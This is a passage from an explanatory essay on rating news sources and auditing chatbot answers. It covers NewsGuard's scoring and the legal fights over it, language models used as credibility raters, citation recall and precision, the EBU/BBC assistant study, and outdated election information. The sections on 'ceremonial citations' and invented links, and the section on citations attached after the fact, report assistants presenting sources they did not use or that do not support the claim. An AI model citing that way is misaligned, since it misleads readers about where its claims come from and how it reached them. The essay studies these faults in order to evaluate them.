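| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Partly |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | Mostly |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 | Mostly |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 | Mostly |
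| Names content creators, with contact or biographical information | 5 | Mostly |

By this count, 25 of the 100 points are mostly free of content judgments, 35 depend on them in part, and 40 depend on them heavily. The three criteria in the middle group combine simple checks with content judgments. A rater can check whether a site published a correction in the past year, but a site also fails if it keeps leaving significant false claims uncorrected, so the rater has to know which claims are false. A rater can easily compare a headline with its article, but needs an idea of what a balanced selection of stories would contain to decide whether a site's selection is one-sided.

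NewsGuard argues that there is no liberal or conservative way to run a transparent corrections process. That seems right, and it applies equally to bylines and ad labels. The argument is much less convincing for the criterion with the most points, which concerns false claims. NewsGuard counts a claim as false when clear, credible evidence contradicts it, so that a reasonable person who was careful with the facts would be unlikely to make it. This test works well for a fake quotation, but on a contested topic the two sides often disagree about whether the evidence is clear and who is being reasonable.

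A site found to publish falsehoods can also lose more than the 22 points for the first criterion. NewsGuard lists failing that criterion among the reasons for failing the second, which is worth another 18. The site can lose 12.5 more for leaving the same false claims uncorrected and 10 more for putting them in headlines. If all of this applies, one disagreement about the facts affects 62.5 points. All-or-nothing scoring increases the effect, because two sites with nearly the same record can end up 22 points apart. NewsGuard concedes that partial credit might be more precise, but considers it impractical when people have to rate thousands of sites.

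Even a disclosure rule leaves some discretion. NewsGuard once cut the score of the *Washington Free Beacon*, a conservative news site, from 87.5 to 80 because it did not consider the site's ownership disclosure "user-friendly". The drop equals the full 7.5 points for ownership. The Washington Free Beacon's *Self-Anointed Media Gatekeeper Lowers 'Free Beacon' Quality Rating After Critical News Coverage* points out that the cut came three months after the site reported on the Democratic leanings of NewsGuard employees. A rater who dislikes a site can be harsh in judging whether its disclosure is easy to find, even though that question is not about politics.

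### China Daily and Newsmax

In June 2026 the Washington Free Beacon reported that NewsGuard gave *China Daily*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese state, 44.5 points and Newsmax, a conservative American outlet, 20. The Free Beacon argued that an AI model trained on such ratings would treat many American sources as less reliable than Chinese propaganda. NewsGuard accused the Free Beacon of cherry-picking.

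The published weights make it possible to work out which criteria produced the gap. Not publishing false content at a significant level is worth 22 points and responsible reporting is worth 18, while every other weight is a multiple of 2.5. *China Daily*'s 44.5 must therefore include the 22 but not the 18, since that leaves 22.5 points for the other criteria. Including only the 18, both, or neither would leave 26.5, 4.5 or 44.5, none of which is a multiple of 2.5. Newsmax's 20 can't include either the 22 or the 18.

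On the remaining seven criteria, *China Daily* earned 22.5 of 60 points and Newsmax earned 20. Nearly all of the gap between their overall scores comes from one pass-fail decision about false content.

NewsGuard's rules suggest how a propaganda outlet could pass that criterion. A newspaper that accurately quotes a lying official has published a true statement about what the official said. Under NewsGuard's rules, a site that repeats such claims uncritically may lose the 18 points for responsible reporting. A government-owned outlet that does so will also lose the 22 points "in some cases", especially if it has no effective charter protecting its independence, and someone at NewsGuard has to decide which cases are bad enough. A censored newspaper can also mislead by omission, since a paper that never mentions a protest publishes nothing false about it. NewsGuard's criteria cover some omissions,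 such as ignoring overwhelming evidence against a claim, but missing stories are harder to find than false sentences.

Both outlets score below 60, NewsGuard's cutoff for "unreliable". A chatbot that used the ratings as a filter would exclude both, so their order wouldn't matter and the *Free Beacon*'s warning would be a poor objection. The warning would be fair if a developer used the raw scores as weights in training, because the order would then matter.

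Removing content judgments would not give the critics the ranking they want. Without the 22-point criterion, *China Daily* would still be 2.5 points ahead of Newsmax. A state newspaper that names its owner, editors and writers and labels its ads could earn all 25 points that are easiest to check. To put *China Daily* below Newsmax, a rater has to decide that its coverage is worse, which is a content judgment, though one that many conservatives and progressives would share.

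### Do the scores favor the left?

Vazquez (2023), writing for the conservative site NewsBusters, found in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* that liberal outlets scored an average of 25 points higher than right-leaning ones. NewsGuard usually responds by citing pairs of outlets in which the right-leaning one scores higher. In its *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), it notes that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* higher than the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* higher than the *Daily Kos*.

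Neither comparison shows much about whether NewsGuard is biased against conservatives. An average depends on which outlets someone includes, and anyone can choose pairs that support their view. The pairs do show that a conservative outlet can earn a good score, so NewsGuard isn't simply rating outlets by their politics. But raters could still be somewhat harsher on conservative outlets in close cases.

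Lühring, a researcher quoted in Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*, explains the gap differently. In this account, US sources, especially right-leaning ones, score lower than those of other countries because many small, highly partisan sites lack editorial practices and transparency measures. If so, the criteria are applied neutrally but still lower the scores of right-leaning sources more. The explanation is most persuasive for the 25 points that a rater can mostly check by looking. For the other 75, a low score could reflect bad journalism, a harsh rater or both, and readers can't tell which from the total.

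NewsGuard could look for harsh raters by having conservatives and progressives rate the same articles with the outlet's name removed, but its published process relies on internal review. An analyst drafts a rating, asks the publisher for comment if the site seems likely to fail a criterion, and sends the draft to at least one senior editor and both chief executives. This should catch careless errors, but it won't catch a blind spot that the whole staff shares.

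### Revising a rating

NewsGuard sometimes changes its scores. It initially gave Mail Online, the *Daily Mail*'s website, a failing "red" rating. After the publisher finally responded to its questions, NewsGuard revised the rating and wrote that "in some important respects their objections are right and we were wrong", Nieman Lab reported. In April 2024, *The New York Times* lost the perfect score it had held since 2018, and the right-leaning British broadcaster GB News also lost points. GB News dismissed NewsGuard as an outfit profiting from "self-created criteria and wholly untested methods" (Maher, 2024, *Newsguard downgrades credibility scores for New York Times, GB News*).

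It is harder to rate an outlet that stays the same while the evidence changes, as with the origin of COVID-19. In 2020 many experts and journalists dismissed the possibility that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, but several governments and scientists later took it seriously. In a November 2024 letter, Brendan Carr, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of judging the possibility of a leak to be misinformation. NewsGuard (2024) disputed that passage of the letter.

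A fair rating depends on exactly what a site wrote. In 2020 it was reasonable to write that the virus may have come from a laboratory, but not that China built it as a weapon, and later support for a possible leak doesn't justify the weapon claim. A site that stated a leak as established fact went beyond the evidence, even if it turns out to be right. Raters who lump these claims together will penalize some careful outlets and will have to apologize when opinion shifts.

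NewsGuard's published process covers sites that improve their practices and lets publishers complain, but it sets out no routine for reviewing old ratings when the evidence on a subject changes. Evaluators could add one by recording which factual claims each low score depends on. If one of those claims later became uncertain, they could find every affected rating, including those of outlets that never complained.

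Sibarium has a related worry about the people behind the scores, recalling that Brill suggested in 2020 that the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a hoax. Reporters later authenticated some of the laptop's emails. Brill's remark was not a rating, but he is a founder and one of the two chief executives who review every rating.

### The legal fight over the ratings

On May 20, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. Its 31 requests covered the company's methods, ratings, customers and communications back to 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages and then, in January 2026, asked the agency to cancel the demand.

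The FTC says the case is about competition. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, explains in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that it was investigating whether advertisers and ad agencies had illegally agreed to withhold ads from certain publishers, using lists of outlets supposedly unsafe for brands. NewsGuard was one of many recipients of civil investigative demands, 17 of which were still open in March 2026. Ferguson argues that this breadth shows the FTC was not punishing NewsGuard for its opinions, and that the costs NewsGuard complains of are normal for any investigation. His concern about boycotts doesn't depend on whether the ratings are accurate, because a secret agreement among competitors to withhold advertising from a publisher would be illegal even if the publisher's rating were fair.

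NewsGuard calls the demand retaliation. It cites statements Ferguson made in late 2024, before he became chairman. He said that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media and that it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a free pass. NewsGuard also says that its legal costs exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. Ferguson replies that the statements only set out enforcement priorities.

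NewsGuard's other complaint is about the conditions the FTC set in September 2025 when it approved a merger between the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic. The conditions effectively stop the merged company from using NewsGuard. According to NewsGuard, the agency revised them after Newsmax objected that an earlier version did not cover NewsGuard. The final order restricts the use of outside services that judge "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or a publisher's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". NewsGuard describes its criteria as apolitical, but the order places adherence to journalistic standards alongside political viewpoints. This suggests that process standards may not be accepted as neutral just because they concern only process.

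NewsGuard sued on February 6, 2026. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026), a free-speech group representing NewsGuard, claims that the FTC retaliated against protected speech, ran an unjustified and burdensome investigation, and used the merger condition to target NewsGuard's journalism. In March, the FTC refused to cancel its demand for records, then withdrew it on April 16. By then it had settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement stops them from steering ads by similar criteria unless an advertiser explicitly asks, and the FTC told the court it no longer needed the records. NewsGuard replied that the settlement had made things worse by shutting it out of more of the market.

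U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that Judge Dabney Friedrich soon denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction, finding that it had not shown irreparable harm, but left it free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed. On October 6, D.C. Circuit judges asked its lawyer what kind of harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

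Complaints come from the left as well. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low score, sued NewsGuard, alleging among other things that it had acted as an arm of the US government. Federal judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the suit in March 2025. According to NewsGuard, she found that the complaint didn't show that the government controlled NewsGuard's decisions, and that the statements Consortium News objected to were expressions of opinion. The finding about opinion protects NewsGuard in court, but it is somewhat at odds with using the scores as a factual measure of reliability. Complaints from both sides also don't show that the ratings are balanced, since a biased rater could easily annoy a few outlets on the side it favors.

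### Agreement among raters

If several organizations rate outlets separately and get similar results, their agreement seems to support all of the ratings. The title of a 2023 comparison by Lin and colleagues in *PNAS Nexus* reports a "high level of correspondence" between different sets of ratings. Complexity Science Hub cites the paper as evidence that NewsGuard's scores match those of other raters.

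Agreement among raters is good evidence that their ratings aren't arbitrary, because a rater who scored outlets by whim would not match the others. But it is weaker evidence of neutrality, as Goldman's point about the guru's followers helps explain. Raters often share a profession, training, and ideas about good journalism, and they can read each other's work. A shared political slant would also make them agree more.

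Correlation, the usual measure of agreement, is also bad at detecting a penalty against one side. Suppose four outlets deserve scores of 90, 30, 90 and 30, and the last two lean right. A biased rater deducts 20 points from each right-leaning outlet and gives 90, 30, 70 and 10. The correlation between the fair and biased scores is still 0.95, out of a maximum of 1, because the difference between good and bad outlets is much larger than the penalty. Likewise, when a large set of websites ranges from respected newspapers to fake-news sites, raters can agree very well overall and still disagree about the partisan but professional outlets that people argue over.

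Agreement would be more impressive between raters with opposing politics, especially if neither had seen the other's scores. An evaluator could also report agreement separately for left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in the middle of the range, where a penalty would be easier to see.

### Language models as raters

An evaluator with thousands of pages to rate may want to use a language model. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models do this, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all of which are now old. They asked each model to label 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable based on their homepages, then compared the labels with NewsGuard's.

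The models caught 85 to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They were worse at recognizing reliable sites, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Some of these mistakes probably occurred because a homepage seldom shows whether a newspaper corrects its errors. In a comparison with a second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, the models matched more than 90% of its ratings for sites with high or low credibility, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the medium-credibility sites unreliable.

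The mistakes also had a political pattern. To compare groups fairly, Loru and colleagues repeatedly drew equal samples of 40 sites for each combination of political leaning and reliability. Among sites that NewsGuard rates reliable, the models rated right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones, even though conservatives already accuse NewsGuard of being too harsh on right-leaning outlets. The models' judgments of political leaning agreed well with NewsGuard's, so a model may be more useful for checking whether an answer draws on several political camps than for deciding which camp is reliable.

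The models did almost as well when they received only a site's web address and not its pages. Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the relevant sites a model finds with how often its picks are right. Apparently the models mostly recalled an outlet's reputation. That can be useful information, but it isn't an assessment of the page, and an outlet that has recently improved or declined will get the wrong mark.

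In a smaller experiment, 50 Italian volunteers and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash assessed Italian news sites by the same procedure. Both ranked factual accuracy as the most important criterion. The model usually ranked ownership transparency among its top three, while the volunteers seldom chose it and often put it last. The volunteers' verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's, and the model rejected about 80% of the sites the volunteers had considered reliable. A scheme that matches experts' ratings may therefore not match those of ordinary readers, or the reverse.

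*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three models' ratings of 27 American and 20 German outlets with expert ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and with public surveys broken down by political group. The study used 22,560 prompts that varied in wording and language. All three models matched the experts closely and the public less well. Their ratings of the American outlets were closest to center-left opinion, but there was no such consistent pattern for the German ones.

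Counting these models as additional independent raters would be a mistake. Expert ratings are on the web and may be in the training data, and NewsGuard licenses its scores to AI companies. One of the three models, GPT-OSS, sometimes named Media Bias/Fact Check or the bias-rating site AllSides when explaining a rating. Benchmarks can inherit ratings less directly. SourceBench cites a study by Loru and colleagues in support of four of its eight metrics, and that study used NewsGuard as its main standard of comparison. If a chatbot, the LLM judge that grades it, and the benchmark's rubric all rely on the same few organizations, their agreement adds little evidence about a source's quality.

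An evaluator can at least measure how much a model relies on an outlet's reputation by borrowing the method that Peters and colleagues used with party names. The evaluator keeps the text of a page, replaces the outlet's name, and checks whether the rating changes. If the same article gets a 5 when attributed to *The New York Times* and a 3 when attributed to the *Daily Caller*, the difference comes from the name.

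## Sourcing transparency and whether claims can be checked

Evaluators need to grade sourcing transparency (whether readers can trace and check a claim) separately from provenance (how good its source is), because an answer can openly cite a bad source or fail to cite a good one.

In the study by EBU and BBC, ChatGPT cited a Reddit thread to help explain why eastern Germans vote for the AfD party. Reddit is a weak source for that, but ChatGPT linked to the thread, so readers could see where the claim came from and discount it. Chatbots can also leave good sources uncited. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They traced some claims to pages that the chatbot's search had returned but the answer never cited, so readers could not judge the quality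 of those pages.

Some answers have no pages to cite, because the model did not search. When Amani and colleagues gave four models the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany.

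Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a voter ID law reduced turnout, and the answer contains eight claims and ten citations.

| | Citations | Citations that support the claim | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims 1 to 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes, all four |
| Claim 5 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Claim 6 | 1 | 1, but only for half of the claim | No |
| Claim 7 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Claim 8 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 5 of 8 claims |

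Recall is 5 out of 8, or 62.5%, and precision is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Precision depends on how the evaluator treats claim 6. The LLM judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, has instructions to accept a citation that supports some key points of a statement. A stricter judge would reject the citation for claim 6, and precision would drop to 60%.

A model can raise both scores by saying less. If the chatbot deleted claims 6, 7 and 8, recall would rise to 100% and precision to 86%. That would be an improvement if the three claims were false, but not if claim 8 was a well-known finding that contradicts the rest of the answer. Both scores also weight every claim equally, so a wrong date in the background counts as much as an unsupported turnout figure.

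The two scores can differ widely in practice. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) measured a precision of 87.6% but a recall of only 64.5% for AI-Q, a system that writes research reports. Most of its citations were sound, but more than a third of its claims lacked full support. Two simple changes each raised recall by 5% and precision by 3% to 7% without significantly affecting report quality. One of them only added citation guidance to the prompt, so developers can apparently fix some of these gaps with little effort.

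### The EBU and BBC study

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of four assistants, in 14 languages. At these broadcasters, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They graded the answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing (adding a slant that the cited source does not contain) and context.

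Journalists judged whether the sources an assistant provided supported its claims, and reported no issues, some issues or significant issues with sourcing. An answer with no direct links also counted as having a significant issue. The journalists rated each answer as a whole, so the results don't translate into recall or precision.

| | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
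| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All answers | 45% | 31% |

Gemini produced more than half of the significant sourcing issues. Without its answers, the overall share of answers with such issues would fall from 31% to 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and it made wrong or unverifiable claims about its sources in 54%. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini credited its explanation to CBC News, but none of the five sources it listed were from CBC.

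Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, complained of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but do not support its claims. In a related case, the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about the name "Gulf of America". Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three. The others included articles about first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. A precision score based only on citations in the text would not count these extra pages, because they were not attached to any claim.

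Some assistants also invented links. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK pointed out that a dead link to its site could make readers think it had quietly removed an article on a polarizing topic. A companion toolkit from the BBC and EBU lists invented links separately from unverifiable statements about sources and wrong credit for syndicated articles.

Many readers will never notice these faults. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

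The journalists who rated the answers worked for the publishers whose content was at stake. Public broadcasters compete with chatbots for readers, and the report calls for regulators to act and for AI companies to link prominently to original content. CBC/Radio-Canada is among the media organizations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names kept raters from favoring one brand, but it could not rule out a bias against AI answers in general. But journalists who know their own coverage are also unusually good at noticing when an assistant misreports it.

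The wording of the prompts is a bigger problem for the Gemini figures. Broadcasters requested their own content in the prompts, with wording such as "Use NPR sources where possible." The EBU and BBC suggest this may be why Gemini so often named a broadcaster without linking to it. If so, people who ask a question without requesting a particular source would see that fault less often.

The share of answers with significant sourcing issues ranged from 14% at one broadcaster to 51% at another. Some newsrooms may have been stricter than others, or the assistants may have worked better in some languages. The study was not designed to separate these explanations.

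The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The EBU does not seem to have published a rerun. The results are a poor guide to current products. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% to 37% between its first study, published in February 2025, and this one.

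### Newer audits

More recent audits find that links usually work but the linked pages often don't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC had 14 models write research reports, then checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. Support for the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

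When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support score dropped from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. Readers may therefore be wrong to take a long list of working links as a sign of care.

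Some of the low scores may reflect the scoring method. The software treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it. If a model cites a page only for the last sentence of a paragraph, the judge still tests the earlier sentences against that page.

Scores also vary a lot between audits. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which support ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Audits differ in their questions, in how they divide a text into claims and in how strict their judges are, so it makes little sense to compare their percentages.

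Oumi, an AI start-up working for *The New York Times*, analyzed 4,326 Google searches to test AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. Together, these figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable fell from about 54% to 40%.

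Google says the study has "serious holes". According to Oumi, GPT-5 judged whether the answers were correct, and Oumi's own model judged whether the pages supported them. The verifiability figures therefore depend on a product Oumi has an interest in promoting. If the study's figures are roughly right, answers became more accurate but harder to check.

### Citations attached after the fact

Even a citation that supports its claim may not show where the claim came from. A model can produce an answer from what it learned in training, then search for a page that agrees and cite it. Researchers call a citation correct if the page supports the claim, and faithful only if the model actually used the page to produce the claim.

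Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily they could change which passage a model cited. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a question and five passages, and told it to cite one passage for each sentence. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

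The citation moved to the altered passage for 13% of claims across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model by rewarding it for correct final answers. These agents were no better at resisting the planted words, and the experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of about seven percentage points. Developers who want faithful citations will probably have to reward them directly.

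The experiment shows that matching words can be enough to make the model cite a source. It does not show that 13% of ordinary citations are unfaithful, because real web pages don't usually end with four words copied from the answer, and the model's original citation for Ledger was sensible. A citation that did not change in the test could still have been added after the model had settled on its answer.

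Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then swapped internal signals between the two runs to see which ones made the model more or less likely to add a citation. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the model matched the word "Uganda" in the question with the same word in the document at an early step, and later parts of the network built on that match. The model's internal state when it gave the answer was not among the strongest influences, though we would expect it to be if the citation depended on how the model had reached the answer.

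The researchers restored more than 90% of missing citations by amplifying the parts of the network involved in citing, and this had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. The result suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes in this model. The researchers tested this on questions with a single short answer, and much larger systems may work differently.

Readers can use a supporting page to check a claim however the model found the page, just as a judge can check a case that a lawyer looked up after remembering the rule. On a contested topic, though, readers may also take citations as a sign that the model studied the evidence before reaching its conclusion. The model could instead have started with a conclusion from its training and collected pages that agree. Its answer could still have 100% recall and precision, as could the two minimum-wage answers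 that each drew on one side of the literature. High scores show that readers can check the claims, but they don't show how the model arrived at them.

An evaluator can get some evidence of whether an answer depended on the cited pages by removing them from the model's input and asking again. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need them.

### Where content judgments enter

Of the four process standards, sourcing transparency can probably be applied most neutrally, because people of any politics can check whether a claim appears on the cited page without deciding whether the page is right.

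Before checking citations, a rater has to decide which claims need them. *DEEPRUBRIC* tells its judge to require a citation for concrete factual claims, numbers, comparisons and attributions, but not for transitions or summaries of claims the answer has already cited. That leaves open whether common knowledge needs a citation. In the EBU and BBC study, Gemini told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Türkiye's status outside the EU was too widely known to need a link. Few people would object to that, but "immigrants commit fewer crimes than citizens" seems obvious to some readers and outrageous to others, and a rater who already believes it is less likely to notice that the source is missing. Requiring a source for every factual claim would remove most of this discretion but make the answer more cluttered.

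Raters also have to decide whether a paraphrase is fair. Some bad paraphrases are obvious. Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that according to GPB he had not. Small changes are harder to catch. If a page reports that overdose deaths fell 4% in the year after a law took effect, and the answer says the law cut deaths by 4%, the answer has added a causal claim that the page does not make. A rater who thinks the law worked may not notice. Such errors are common. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes STORM, an academic forerunner of today's research agents, whose remaining citation errors came mostly from unsupported inferences and inaccurate paraphrase rather than invented sources. Printing the relevant passage next to each claim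 would make such errors easier to spot.

Omissions are even harder to detect. A page might report that a policy raised wages and add two paragraphs later that the effect disappeared in a larger sample. An answer that cites only the first finding would get full marks for recall and precision. A rater can look for such caveats on the page, but has to judge which ones are important enough to mention. Noticing that a whole study is missing, as in the minimum-wage example, requires knowledge of the literature.

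### Extracting sources automatically

Checking citations by hand takes a lot of work, as the EBU and BBC study's use of 271 journalists suggests, so evaluators want models to do more of it. A model that audits sourcing first has to identify which statements came from which source. *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations* (Vincent, Shi and Fang, 2026) tested 13 models on this task at Santa Clara University. Trained students had marked about 645 sourced statements in 43 news articles and recorded the type, name and title of each source. They also recorded the "source justification", the text that explains why the reporter included that source.

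Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* (2026) gives the scores:

| What the model had to find | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Sourced statement | 62% | 84% |
| Type of source | 88% | 93% |
| Name of source | 80% | 90% |
| Title of source | 80% | 89% |
| Source justification | 28% | 56% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 80% at finding sourced statements, which the center considers the minimum for practical use. GPT-5, though newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 74%. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so current systems may do better.

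Names and titles are easy for a model to extract because reporters present them in standard ways. The justification for quoting a source is harder because it can take any form and appear anywhere in the article. In a story about how a Florida law affects transgender people, the reporter quotes a policy associate at the advocacy group Equality Florida. The job title appears beside the name, but the justification is a passage explaining that the associate is transgender and lost an "X" gender marker when transferring a driver's license from Massachusetts. Readers may disagree about how much weight personal experience deserves in a debate over such a law, but they can still agree on which passage explains why the reporter quoted this person. A model can therefore extract the passage without settling the disagreement.

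The benchmark uses news articles. Chatbot answers are easier in one respect, because they often link to their sources, and Onweller and colleagues extracted the links with ordinary software, without a language model. A model's ability to extract sources matters most for attributions in words, such as "economists say" or "according to the ministry". If the model overlooks these, it will also leave them out of the count of claims, so an answer full of vague attributions could get a high recall score.

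## Timeliness and changing evidence

A page can support a claim that is no longer true. When the BBC asked Copilot in 2025 whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was underway in Oxford. The EBU and BBC found that its source was a BBC article from 2006. A rater who checked only whether the article mentioned the trial would have missed that the information was outdated.

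Timeliness involves three tests:

- Currency: does the answer use the information available when the user asked?
- Date disclosure: can a reader tell how old the information is?
- Equal currency: is the answer as up to date about one side of a dispute as about the other?

An answer can be out of date but still make clear how old its information is. "As of March 2025, the pope is Francis" was out of date two months later, but the date would have warned readers to check. US intelligence agencies disclosed a similar date in *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, which came out in October 2021 and notes at the top that it uses information through August. Readers who saw only the publication date might assume the agencies had considered two more months of evidence.

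An answer can be equally up to date on both sides of a question even if its sources differ in age. If one side's best study dates from 2022 and nobody has improved on it, an answer that cites it is up to date. But an answer about tariffs that uses this year's price data and a 2019 jobs forecast is out of date on jobs if this year's jobs data are available.

### How answers go stale

Developers train a model on text from before a cutoff date, so information about later events can reach it only through searches or users. In May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that he was the current pope. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS the same, and gave the date of his death in that answer. Training data contain twelve years of articles about Francis as pope, which may outweigh one recent page.

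Searching helps only if the model finds a current page and reads it properly. Old pages stay online with no notice that the facts have changed. Months after Donald Trump's re-election, Gemini once described it as a possibility while citing a White House page that contained the correct information.

Some pages show no date. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, put no date in the text of *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. ODNI's separate *Document Index* (2026) dates the release to June 18, 2026, but it also dates an email to July 26, 2026, more than a month later, so even a printed date can be wrong. A model may find a date in a page's code instead. The code of the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) gives August 15, 2025 as the date it was last modified, but fixing a typo can reset such a date even if none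 of the facts are updated.

### Fast-moving news

The EBU and BBC also compared results by news story, leaving out sourcing faults. They found significant issues in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake and 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

These percentages include answers that journalists marked down for missing context or for mixing opinion with fact, as well as for stale facts. That probably explains part of the trade-war result, since people disagree about what a trade war is. The earthquake is better evidence of a timeliness problem. It struck in March 2025, and the broadcasters asked about it in late May and early June, when the toll was no longer changing quickly. Yle attributes the errors to assistants combining articles from different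 dates. An answer might take the number of dead from the second day and the number of missing from the second week, and so describe a situation that never existed.

### Changed voting rules

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), published in September 2026 by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a disinformation research group, tested six models on US election questions. The researchers chose ten states, partly because several had recently changed their rules. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions about disputed claims, such as whether voting machines can be hacked. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search available, for 2,400 answers in total.

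The researchers' "accuracy and timeliness" measure applies to the ordinary questions. They wrote a full answer to each question from official sources. A language model then flagged possible faults in the AI answers, and seven analysts sorted the AI answers into four groups: accurate and complete, incomplete or unclear, outdated, and wrong in some other way. An answer counted as outdated if it presented an earlier election's arrangements or a superseded law as current.

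In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise wrong. GPT-5.5 did best with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. These totals don't measure timeliness well because most of the faults were omissions. DeepSeek stood out for outdated information, relying on past election cycles in 20% of its English answers. In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%, and the share that were outdated or otherwise wrong rose from 12% to 18%.

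Many of the outdated answers would have been correct a few years earlier:

| State | What models told voters | The rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | You have five business days after Election Day to fix a signature mismatch | Five calendar days |
| Pennsylvania | A missing or wrong date on the envelope can void your mail ballot | A date error alone can't void it, after a 2025 court ruling |
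| Minnesota | The witness for your absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any adult US citizen, since 2024 |

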